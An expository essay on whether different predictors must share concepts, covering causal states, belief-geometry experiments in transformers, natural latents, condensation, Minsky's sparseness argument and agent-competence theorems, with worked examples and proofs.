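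For every pair of pasts, Riechers and colleagues compared the theoretical similarity of the two corresponding points with their similarity in a linear map of the network's activity. The $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the Bloch Walk, the Moon process and Mess3. When they instead tried to fit the beliefs of a conventional model that remembers only the last three tokens, the $R^2$ was 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network arranged the points in almost the same way, although they process sequences very differently.

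These results agree with the theorem. Two pasts share a point in the disc only if they give the same forecast, so the disc groups pasts the same way the causal states do. It also gives the groups coordinates, with similar forecasts close together. The experiment shows that the agreement doesn't depend on architecture, but because all the networks learned from the same sequences, it can't show whether networks trained on different data would agree.

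### Closer to real language

Nobody can write down the causal states of English, so the evidence from realistic text is weaker. To get around this, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in generated text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged it along one of eight unrelated internal directions at each token. From one token to the next, the direction usually stayed the same, and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

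A linear map from its activity to the ideal observer's beliefs had an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. But another network, trained on text where the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only 0.08 from having learned how they follow one another. That difference vanished before the first change of direction in each document, where the order of the ring doesn't help.

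In an ordinary language model, researchers also have to guess which variables to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that might encode beliefs. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed at least one of two tests of whether the group's features combined predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Changing the encoded belief also seemed to steer the text in only one of those five, and some random control groups scored almost as well on steering. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

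### Different data and different questions

The theorem compares predictors that receive the same data. Suppose a second predictor of the even process sees only every other digit. The parity of the 1s it sees is no longer enough. If it has seen $n$ 1s since the last 0, its best forecast for the chance that the next visible digit is 0 is

$$\frac{n+1}{2(n+2)},$$

which is 25% right after a 0, then 33%, 37.5% and 40%, and gradually approaches 50%. Every value of $n$ gives a different forecast, so this predictor has to keep the full count and has infinitely many causal states. With half the data, the best predictor needs a larger memory and a different concept.

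The predictors must also forecast the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that if two pasts agree about the next few digits and differ only later, a predictor that forecasts only those few digits can treat them as the same. Similarly, in the even process, knowing the parity changes the forecast for the digit 20 places ahead by only about one part in a million, so a predictor that forecasts only that digit could ignore the parity and lose almost no accuracy.

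These conditions explain why the theorem alone doesn't imply that predictors must share energy or any other coarse concept. Suppose two predictors receive the exact microstate of the helium and must predict what every atom will do. Different microstates never evolve into the same one, so each is its own causal state, and the smallest summary both predictors must contain is the complete microstate. Energy becomes the smallest sufficient summary only when the data or the question is coarse, as with a question about the long-run velocity of one particle.

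Board games are a similar case. Shai and colleagues point out that in chess or Othello the position on the board determines the chances of all later moves, so a best predictor must track the position. This could explain why other researchers found the board encoded in a network trained on Othello moves. But a real network has far too few numbers to store a separate probability for every possible position, so it must compress this information somehow.

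Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the predictor knows the exact probabilities and that these don't change over time. A network only estimates them from its training data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory specifies which states a trained transformer should track, but not how it will generalize to sequences held out of training.

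### Predictors that fall slightly short

A predictor can be nearly optimal without containing the causal state. Suppose each digit in a binary sequence repeats the one before it 55% of the time. The best predictor has to remember the last digit, which takes one bit, but this reduces its uncertainty about the next digit only from 1 bit to 0.993. A predictor that remembered nothing and always gave each digit a 50% chance would do nearly as well, and it would have no concept in common with the best one.

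Training can favour one kind of imperfect summary. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint belief about all five can vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Because the processes were independent, five separate beliefs with two dimensions each would hold the same information in ten dimensions. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, so it had learned to represent the parts separately.

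The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so evidence about one process now affects what it should believe about the others, and five separate beliefs no longer give the best forecasts. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the amount of noise. With little noise they stayed near ten dimensions throughout training, but with more noise they slowly expanded later and the predictions improved. Early in training, networks can therefore share a summary because they all tend to split the world into parts, even when the best predictor would keep the connections between those parts.

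### Generating a sequence is different from predicting it

A machine can generate the sequence with 55% repeats using less memory than the best predictor needs. For each digit, it either copies the last digit, with probability 10%, or tosses a fair coin. Half of the tosses match the last digit, which brings the repeats to 55%. If the machine selects between copying and tossing one step ahead, it doesn't need to store the last digit when a toss comes next. It then has three hidden states, "toss", "copy a 0" and "copy a 1", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Their entropy is 0.57 bits, compared with one bit for the best predictor.

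An observer can't save memory in this way, because the digits don't reveal when the machine will toss the coin. In general, as *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) explains,

$$\text{predictable information} \;\le\; \text{memory to generate} \;\le\; \text{memory to predict}.$$

In this example the first quantity is about 0.007 bits, the second is at most 0.57 and the third is 1. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) derives the smallest generators for sequences of this type, in which only the last digit matters for predicting the next. Which of three designs is smallest depends on the probabilities, and the gap between generating and predicting is widest when the digits are almost independent. *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) says there is no systematic way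 to find the smallest generator for sequences in general.

This limits what we can infer about shared concepts from shared predictions, because people often explain what they see by imagining a mechanism behind it. One scientist might describe the sequence as coin tosses with occasional copying, while another might describe it as a digit that flips 45% of the time. Both must remember the last digit to forecast as well as possible, and their forecasts will always be identical. But only the first has the concept of a copied digit, and no amount of data from the sequence could show which of them is right. Two predictors will agree on hidden variables like this one only if the world meets further conditions, such as the redundancy that Wentworth's natural latents require.

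## When one predictor's concept can be computed from another's

The scientist who thinks in copied digits and the one who thinks in flipped digits will never disagree about a forecast. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew wide attention to the general problem that two theories can have exactly the same testable consequences and still be completely different inside. Some of these differences are harmless because one theory can be translated into the other. In an example of Henri Poincaré's that Quine discussed, one theory describes an infinite space, and another describes a finite space in which everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre. No measurement can tell them apart, but a fixed formula turns every distance in one theory into a distance in the other. The two scientists' theories can't be translated this way, because no formula turns "copied" into something the second scientist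 already believes in.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such a conversion must exist. They imagine two predictors, Alice and Bob, who expect to observe the same things but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

People share concepts easily, which is some reason to expect that one predictor's concept can be computed from another's. Children learn new words from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures, and it would take about that many labelled examples to pick out an arbitrary set of them as "the dogs". A child must therefore have narrowed down the candidates enormously before hearing the word.

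### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem is about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice and Bob agree on what these parts are and on their joint probabilities. For example, suppose someone draws a playing card and writes two letters, each giving the card's suit and a random number from 1 to 8, with the two numbers picked separately. $X_1$ is the content of the first letter and $X_2$ is the content of the second.

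A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the two parts if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

The suit mediates between the letters, because someone who knows it learns nothing more about the second letter by reading the first. (When the latent is a function of $X_1$, this is the earlier condition for a mediating concept, applied to forecasts of $X_2$.)

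A latent is *redundant* if either part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. The suit is redundant, and so is its colour (red or black). A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant.

Real latents meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. With two parts, the mediation error is the information that the parts still share once the latent is known, $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part, $H(\Lambda\mid X_j)$, for whichever part leaves more. For the letters:

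| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The suit | 0 | 0 |
| The suit's colour | 1 bit | 0 |
| Everything in the first letter | 0 | 3 bits |
| A constant, which carries no information | 2 bits | 0 |

The latents that mediate perfectly contain at least the suit, and those that are perfectly redundant contain at most the suit.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

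This is true in general. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator, and let $p$ be the probability, given $\lambda$, that $f_1(X_1)$ equals some value $a$. Since $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, $p$ is also the probability that $f_2(X_2)$ equals $a$, and the probability that both do. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\lambda$, so the probability that both equal $a$ is $p \times p$. Hence $p = p^2$, and $p$ must be 0 or 1. Knowing $\lambda$ therefore determines the value of $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

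The approximate version starts from the identity

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1).$$

The last term is at most $\epsilon_1$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ after seeing $X_1$. The term before it is the information that $\Lambda'$ and $X_1$ share beyond what $\Lambda$ explains. If $X_2$ determined $\Lambda'$ completely, this couldn't exceed the mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$. Otherwise it can exceed it by at most $\epsilon_2$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ after seeing $X_2$. So

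$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 .$$

To prove the translation theorem, suppose Alice's latent is natural. Redundancy makes it a function of $X_1$, so it has a definite meaning in Bob's model too. Bob's latent mediates, because the theorem requires each latent to fully explain how the two parts are related. Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's.

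Second, suppose Alice's latent mediates but she wants the guarantee to hold for *every* latent that Bob could use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain once it is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. The guarantee therefore requires Alice's latent to be redundant and, since it also mediates, natural.

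Only Alice's latent has to be natural. Bob's can contain any amount of extra detail, so it may not be a function of hers. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how they label the same information.

For the two scientists, let $X_1$ be one digit of their sequence and $X_2$ the next. The first scientist's latent, with the values "toss", "copy a 0" and "copy a 1", mediates between the two digits. But a single digit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent's value, so the latent is far from redundant, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the second scientist can work it out. The two digits share only about 0.007 bits of information, so a constant is very nearly a natural latent between them. Agreeing about the next digit therefore doesn't require the scientists to share any concept.

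### A coin flipped two thousand times

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a bent coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Before flipping, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The redundant latent is the median flip of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often there.

The first batch determines this majority exactly, and the second nearly always has the same one. After seeing the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority is about 0.058 bits on average. A rough check gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. The chance that the bias lies that close to one half is about 6%, and in those cases the majority is almost a fair toss, with an uncertainty of about one bit.

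The theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice and implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch contributes no error, so the inequality above tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits.

However, the majority isn't a natural latent, because the batches share about 3.9 bits of information (by the formulas in the example), much more than the majority captures. The exact bias isn't one either, because no batch reveals it to every decimal place. Suppose Carol instead sorts the bias into ten equal bands. By a similar estimate, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, and the batches still share about 1 bit that the band doesn't explain. Narrower bands would explain more but would be harder to recover from one batch.

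So with 1,000 flips per batch, the bias is only a rough natural latent. If Bob's latent fully explains how the batches are related, it can leave at most about 0.6 of the 3.3 bits in Carol's band undetermined. With more flips, Bob and Carol would agree on more decimal places.

### Temperature in distant parts of a gas

A gas has far more particles than Carol has flips. Suppose a box of helium has stood long enough to reach equilibrium, and Alice and Bob know only that its temperature is between 0 and 100 °C. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the microstates of two cubic-millimetre regions at opposite ends of the box.

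Each cubic millimetre contains about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ atoms at atmospheric pressure. Their velocities determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree, and both ends give almost the same answer, so the temperature is redundant to that precision. It also mediates between the two ends, at least approximately, because chaotic collisions leave distant atoms with almost nothing else in common. The two cubic millimetres share more than 20 bits of information about the temperature and, as with the coin, only the last few digits are uncertain.

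The natural latent depends on which parts we compare. Suppose a sliding, insulating wall divides the box into two chambers, and we don't know the amount or temperature of the gas in each. The wall moves until the pressures are equal, but the temperatures can stay different. The natural latent between the chambers is therefore just the pressure, while between two regions of the same chamber it is both the pressure and the temperature. If the wall instead conducts heat but can't move, the chambers reach the same temperature, but their pressures can differ.

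### Why exact natural latents are rare

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$ and the two parts are otherwise unrelated. Most related things fail the first requirement. For example, if two thermometers in the same room each have a random error of up to a tenth of a degree, their readings are closely related, but only constant functions of the two readings always agree.

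Small parts often don't have even an approximate natural latent. A single coin flip reveals very little about the coin's bias, so the bias isn't redundant across three single flips. Grouping the flips into large batches solves this problem. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

Conserved quantities can provide the certainty that an exact natural latent needs. If $X_1$ is the state of an isolated gas at noon and $X_2$ its state at one o'clock, the energy computed from either is the same. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case with a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If, over a long period, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest retains no information about where it started, the conserved component should be an approximate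 natural latent between the first state and the last.

As with causal states, the natural latent is the energy of the gas only if the descriptions are coarse. Two complete microstates at different times determine each other, so the natural latent between them is the whole microstate. If the descriptions are given to a finite number of decimal places, the later one gives no information about the earlier one except its energy.

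### What follows for a perfect simulator

Suppose Bob is a perfect simulator whose latent is the microstate of the whole box. This latent mediates between the two cubic millimetres because it fixes the position and velocity of every atom in both. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice's temperature is a function of Bob's latent. But we already knew that temperature can be computed from the microstate, and the theorem doesn't show that Bob reasons with temperature.

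The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to what they will see. They might do so before anyone measures the gas. Once Bob has measured every atom, his forecasts are much more precise than Alice's, so the theorem no longer applies. The temperature can still be computed from what he knows.

Alice's concept may also be hard to extract from Bob's latent, even if it is a function of that latent. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored his latent scrambled by such a function, it would still determine Alice's concept, but nobody could compute her concept from it in practice. Wentworth replied that he completely agreed and that this had become his main topic of work.

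Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons real systems might use natural latents internally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must pass information through a channel with limited capacity to make its predictions might come to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that must not depend on any single input. They present these reasons as intuition rather than a theorem, and neither applies to a simulator with unlimited memory and perfect inputs.

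### From infinite chains to finite errors

Wentworth's earlier results were much harder to apply to real systems. The best known is the *Telephone theorem*, named after the game where people whisper a message down a line. Let $M_1 \to M_2 \to M_3 \to \dots$ be a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. The information that $M_n$ carries about $M_1$ can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, the forecast $P(M_1 \mid M_n)$ stops changing from one stage to the next. Wentworth summarized this by saying that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

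But information can take many steps to disappear. Suppose people pass along a single bit, and each of them gets it wrong 1% of the time. After 10 people, the message still carries 0.56 bits about the original. After 100, it carries 0.013, and in the limit it carries nothing. The theorem describes only the limit, but the message would still be very useful to the tenth person.

Soares objected that the mathematics needed infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows. He noted that physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and break down at infinity, but Wentworth's worked at infinity and broke down for finite systems. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same criticism, using a gear as their example. The gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost in the noise long before it reaches another galaxy, so a theorem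 about infinite distance leaves out the case people care about. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

The 2025 theorem answers this objection. It needs only two parts, which can be finite, and gives an explicit bound for any size of error, as in the coin example.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's other criticism also applies to the new theorem. Wentworth had cited the Telephone theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a fairly small summary. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it also holds for chains that pass on everything, and Wentworth agreed that he had claimed too much. Natural latents can be large too. If both letters in the card example contained the same encyclopedia, the natural latent between them would include all of it. Whether the shared information in our world is usually small is an empirical question that neither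 theorem answers.

### Who decides what the parts are

The results also depend on how we divide the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. We can tell which side from either particle's position, so the side is redundant. But we could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. Then we can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant.

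Wentworth answers that physics provides the right division. Influences travel from place to place, so separate regions of space and time are a natural choice for separate variables. A predictor would have no reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant regions, and its senses wouldn't normally deliver them in that form. Predictors could still describe each region in their own way, but relabelling the states of one region doesn't change what that region reveals about another.

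Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced. The centre of mass seems a reasonable variable to them, and many small local changes of description can add up to one that involves distant regions. Sensors can also mix regions. Each raw measurement in an MRI scanner combines signals from a whole slice of the body, and software has to turn the measurements back into a picture. This reconstruction supports Wentworth, though its purpose is to make a picture for people to look at.

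Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem assumes only that Alice and Bob can agree on *some* pair of parts, not that one division is uniquely correct. This is easy to accept for two ends of a box of gas, but it is a substantial assumption for two predictors with very different senses, and the theorem does not justify it.

### Dogs, chairs and the number three

Some everyday concepts look like good candidates for natural latents. Any piece of a rigid chair reveals the position and orientation of the whole, at least to someone who knows the chair's shape. Given these, the small vibrations of pieces that are far apart are roughly independent.

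Dogs are a harder case because individual dogs can't serve as the parts. A three-legged dog would give the wrong idea of how many legs dogs usually have. Wentworth instead uses large random groups of dogs. We would learn similar things about legs, fur and genes from two groups of 10,000, and once we knew these general facts about dogs, we might learn little more about one group by studying the other. But the general facts include the typical dog genome, which Wentworth puts at about 1.2 gigabytes and which hardly anyone who uses the word "dog" knows. He regards it as an open question why people organise their thinking around a latent whose value they mostly don't know.

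A single atom reveals almost nothing about whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant across the animal's atoms. We could relax the condition and require only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the answer. But it is possible to construct variables so that any smaller sample reveals nothing, so the proofs don't carry over without further assumptions. The number three is harder still, because if a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, none of them reveals that there are three things.

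For most human concepts, no one has shown that both errors are small. A single natural latent also can't express how concepts overlap. Two firs have more in common with each other than either has with an oak, so a latent that held only what all trees share would leave much of the firs' resemblance unexplained.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) deals with this by using many latents, each of which applies to its own set of variables. According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the theory's claim is that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on it.

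Demski (2025), in a review also titled *Condensation*, explains the theory by analogy to an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. The questions stand for the variables of interest, and the notebooks stand for the predictor's latents.

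We can illustrate this by adding a third letter to the card example. Each letter contains the suit (2 bits) and its own random number (3 bits). The first two also carry the same stamp, in one of 16 designs (4 bits). The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch to report the contents of various letters.

| Notebooks | Letter 3 | Letter 1 | Letters 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
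| One for everything | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A complete one for each letter | 5 | 9 | 18 | 23 |
| One each for the suit, the stamp and the three numbers | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Smallest possible | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Ordinary compression minimises only the last column, so the single notebook is sufficient. The third arrangement reaches the minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a *perfect condensation*. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) calls the advantage "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

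The three letters together have no natural latent. The suit is the most information that all three share, but it doesn't explain why the first two have the same stamp. Similarly, two firs and an oak share the features common to all trees, but the two firs also share features specific to firs. Condensation captures both kinds of shared information. When a natural latent does exist, it gives a simple condensation, with one notebook for the shared information and a separate one for each part's remaining details.

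Eisenstat proves that if two predictors both have perfect condensations of the same variables, their concepts match. More exactly, for any set of questions, such as those about letters 1 and 2, each predictor has a collection of notebooks whose tags include all of these questions, and the contents of either collection determine the contents of the other. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate, and some information may end up in neighbouring notebooks.

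Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any latent that mediates, even an enormous, disorganised record of everything, but they guarantee only that he can compute Alice's one concept. Eisenstat's theorem matches a whole system of concepts if Bob, like Alice, has organised his knowledge efficiently. It doesn't apply to a perfect simulator that keeps a single microstate, because the simulator, like the clerk with one notebook, hasn't organised its knowledge that way.

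A perfect condensation also requires that each notebook can be reconstructed from any one of the variables it helps to answer, which is a form of redundancy. Some data can't be condensed well at all. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third variable records whether the coins match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so a notebook that served two of them would only add weight when a visitor asked about one. But three separate notebooks hold 3 bits in total, while the three answers together contain only 2.

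In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for weaker conditions that still force predictors to agree. In one example, there is a collection of loaded dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolling two of them. It takes many observations to reveal a die's bias. If no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations, two nearly perfect condensations should have matching latents, one for each die. Eisenstat calls the example "a bit artificial" and would like more realistic ones.

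The match can also be looser, with each predictor able to roughly compute the other's concepts without having the same ones. For example, two predictors might summarise a long random walk, in which each step goes up or down by one at random, by its height at certain points. One might use the halfway point, then the middle of each half, and so on, while the other divides the walk at different points. Eisenstat doesn't expect their latents to match one to one, but a few of one predictor's heights would give a good estimate of any one of the other's.

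Scenes with detail at many scales cause a similar difficulty. For a picture of a tree, we might want one latent for its overall shape and smaller ones for its branches. The current conditions work best when the tree is much larger than its branches, because samples that miss a branch entirely can then still reveal the overall shape. But in a real tree, there is no clear gap between these sizes.

Demski also notes that condensation measures only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it. The clerk can follow any instructions in the notebooks instantly, and so would never need a notebook of worked-out results, which would add weight without adding information. A clerk who calculates slowly might depend on one.

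## How limited computing, senses and goals select concepts

Real predictors use time, memory and energy for every calculation. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post on LessWrong, Wentworth uses this to explain why capable systems would rely on coarse concepts that they could in principle do without. He wrote: "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." Reasoning atom by atom gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation, while using a concept that doesn't fit the world takes little computation but leads to wrong predictions.

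The atoms in the litre of helium collide about $10^{32}$ times per second. A computer that worked out $10^{18}$ collisions per second would need about three million years to simulate one second of the gas, whereas calculating the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution from the energy takes a few multiplications. No method that takes so little computing can avoid the energy altogether, because anyone can calculate the energy from the correct long-run forecast.

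For most other concepts, nobody has shown that only one correct method needs little computing. If many do, limited computing would push predictors to use some coarse concepts, but not necessarily the same ones. Wentworth expects few such methods. He thinks each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a capable system would need exponentially more computing, enormous amounts of data, or both to avoid them.

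### Searching through small programs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an earlier reason to expect few alternatives. He argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with intelligent aliens if the aliens cooperated, because both would have had to cope with limited space, time and materials and would have found similar ways to do it.

Dividing the world into objects lets a mind apply what it learned about part of one scene to another. A scene with 50 features has $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion, subsets of features, so a mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice and couldn't learn from experience.

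Minsky's other argument, which he called *sparseness*, is that when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. He tested this by examining Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a list of rules. With two symbols, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all performed a basic form of counting, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes would find counting long before it found anything similar but not identical.

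Arithmetic is also very hard to alter slightly. Suppose we try to leave out 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we repair everything else, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead make 139 equal to 145, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, which is useless for keeping track of real things. Minsky's explanation is that short sets of rules can have endless consequences, but there aren't many short sets of rules. If we change the consequences a little, usually no short set of rules produces the new ones.

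Minsky called his own arguments very weak and accepted that they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. Trees and chairs are probably among them. The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. A program that is short in one language can be longer in another, and for programs as small as Minsky's counters, the difference could change which ones a search finds first.

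### The pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural* uses a small game to argue that shared concepts come mostly from similarities between the systems that use them. The board has six rows of six pixels, each randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half, so a perfect score is 36.

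A player could use a lookup table of 72 rules, one for each combination of pixel and colour. A shorter program needs only four rules, which flip white pixels in the top half, flip black pixels in the bottom half, and leave the other colour alone in each half. It also needs a definition of the two halves and a route around the board. Training that penalises long programs would favour the short program, while training without the penalty might produce the table. Both players treat all the pixels in one half alike, so the half is a mediating concept for both, but it is an explicit concept only in the short program.

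Now suppose that programs must be short, but the player gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. A short program for this game uses "rim" and "inner square" and does not need the halves. Each half contains 8 inner pixels and 10 rim pixels, so knowing which half a pixel is in does not help predict whether it is on the rim. A perfect final board from the original game would score 18 out of 36 under the new rules, the same as the average for a random board.

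One commenter objected that the halves and the rim belong to the scoring rules, not to the board. This seems right, because the pixels start with random colours. No part of the board carries information about another, so a natural abstraction has nothing redundant to summarise. The game shows that goals can determine concepts in a world without regularities, but they may not do so in a world with many regularities. The same commenter pointed out that if the players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

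### Four conditions for agreement

The post concludes that systems share abstractions only if they are alike in four ways. Wentworth accepted one of these conditions and rejected or weakened the others:

| Condition | Example in the post | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similar senses | A system with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue. | Not required, but systems with very different senses must be more capable before they agree. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts. |
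| Similar environments | Someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop. | Required. |
| Similar constraints | A tarantula's brain can't form a good concept of Bulgaria. | Not required, if the constraints still favour general-purpose abilities and the system acquires them. |
| Similar goals | Honeybees have a dance that shows where to find nectar, but most people have no use for the concept. | Not required, with the same proviso. |

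The post argues that with all four conditions included, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions. Wentworth's version is riskier, since he said that disagreement between systems with different constraints or goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify it. On the senses, another commenter supported him by pointing out that deaf-blind people, some of whom learn to follow speech by feeling the speaker's face, can use the same concepts as everyone else.

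Wentworth's replies rely heavily on general-purpose abilities. He expects a narrow agent to use only some of the natural abstractions, while a general one must be able to pick up nearly all of them when needed. But in the pixel game, more general goals lead to finer groups. A player that must be ready for both scoring rules needs four groups of pixels: the rim and inner parts of each half. A player that must be ready for all $2^{36}$ (about 69 billion) rules that assign a desired colour to each pixel can't put any two pixels in the same group, because some rules assign them different colours. For general goals to produce shared coarse concepts, something has to limit the range of goals or penalize fine distinctions.

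Alex Altair, one of the people whose conversation inspired the post, suggested that small changes to a system's goals might change its concepts only slightly, so that very different concepts would require contrived goals. The pixel game doesn't fit this suggestion well, because the rim rule is about as simple to state as the rule about halves.

### What competence at many goals requires

The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a way to test the appeal to general goals. It shows that an outsider can estimate every transition probability from the choices of an agent that is competent at long sequences of sub-goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of fully visible states and at least two actions, that the probabilities don't change over time, that the agent doesn't choose at random, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

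In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain room opens a door 30% of the time, and that the agent will press it 100 times. Before it starts, it must bet that the door will open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 29, "more than 29" has a 54% chance, so a good agent chooses that. When $r$ is 30, "at most 30" has a 55% chance, so the agent switches. An outsider who tries every value of $r$ will see the switch at 30 and can infer that the probability is about 30%. An agent that always has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success would have to switch at the same point, because in both cases the worse bet has less than 90% of the better bet's chance.

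Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

All agents that meet the theorem's conditions therefore agree approximately about the transition probabilities, because they must all match the same environment. They needn't share coarse concepts. In the pixel game, a competent agent's choices would reveal what moving and flipping do, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has concepts of halves or rims. Richens and colleagues also note that their method recovers the true dynamics of the environment, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions.

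The sealed box of helium doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. An agent acting on the atoms inside can't change the gas's total energy, so some states can't be reached from others. If we give the agent a heater and a cooler, and divide the gas's states into a finite number of groups, the theorem could apply. The outsider could then learn from the agent's choices that the energy never changes while both devices are off. But this information would come as an enormous table of probabilities, and the outsider would still have to discover the concept of energy in it.

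Later versions of the theorem make clearer how much depends on the agent's goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that do well on average, may choose at random and see only part of their environment. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and 10% after another. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so it wins half its bets on average. If it could tell the histories apart, it would win 90%. Doing well therefore requires a memory that separates the two histories, but only if some test depends on the difference. For example, an agent that only bets on whether a gas's pressure will pass a limit needs to store no more information than the safety switch does.

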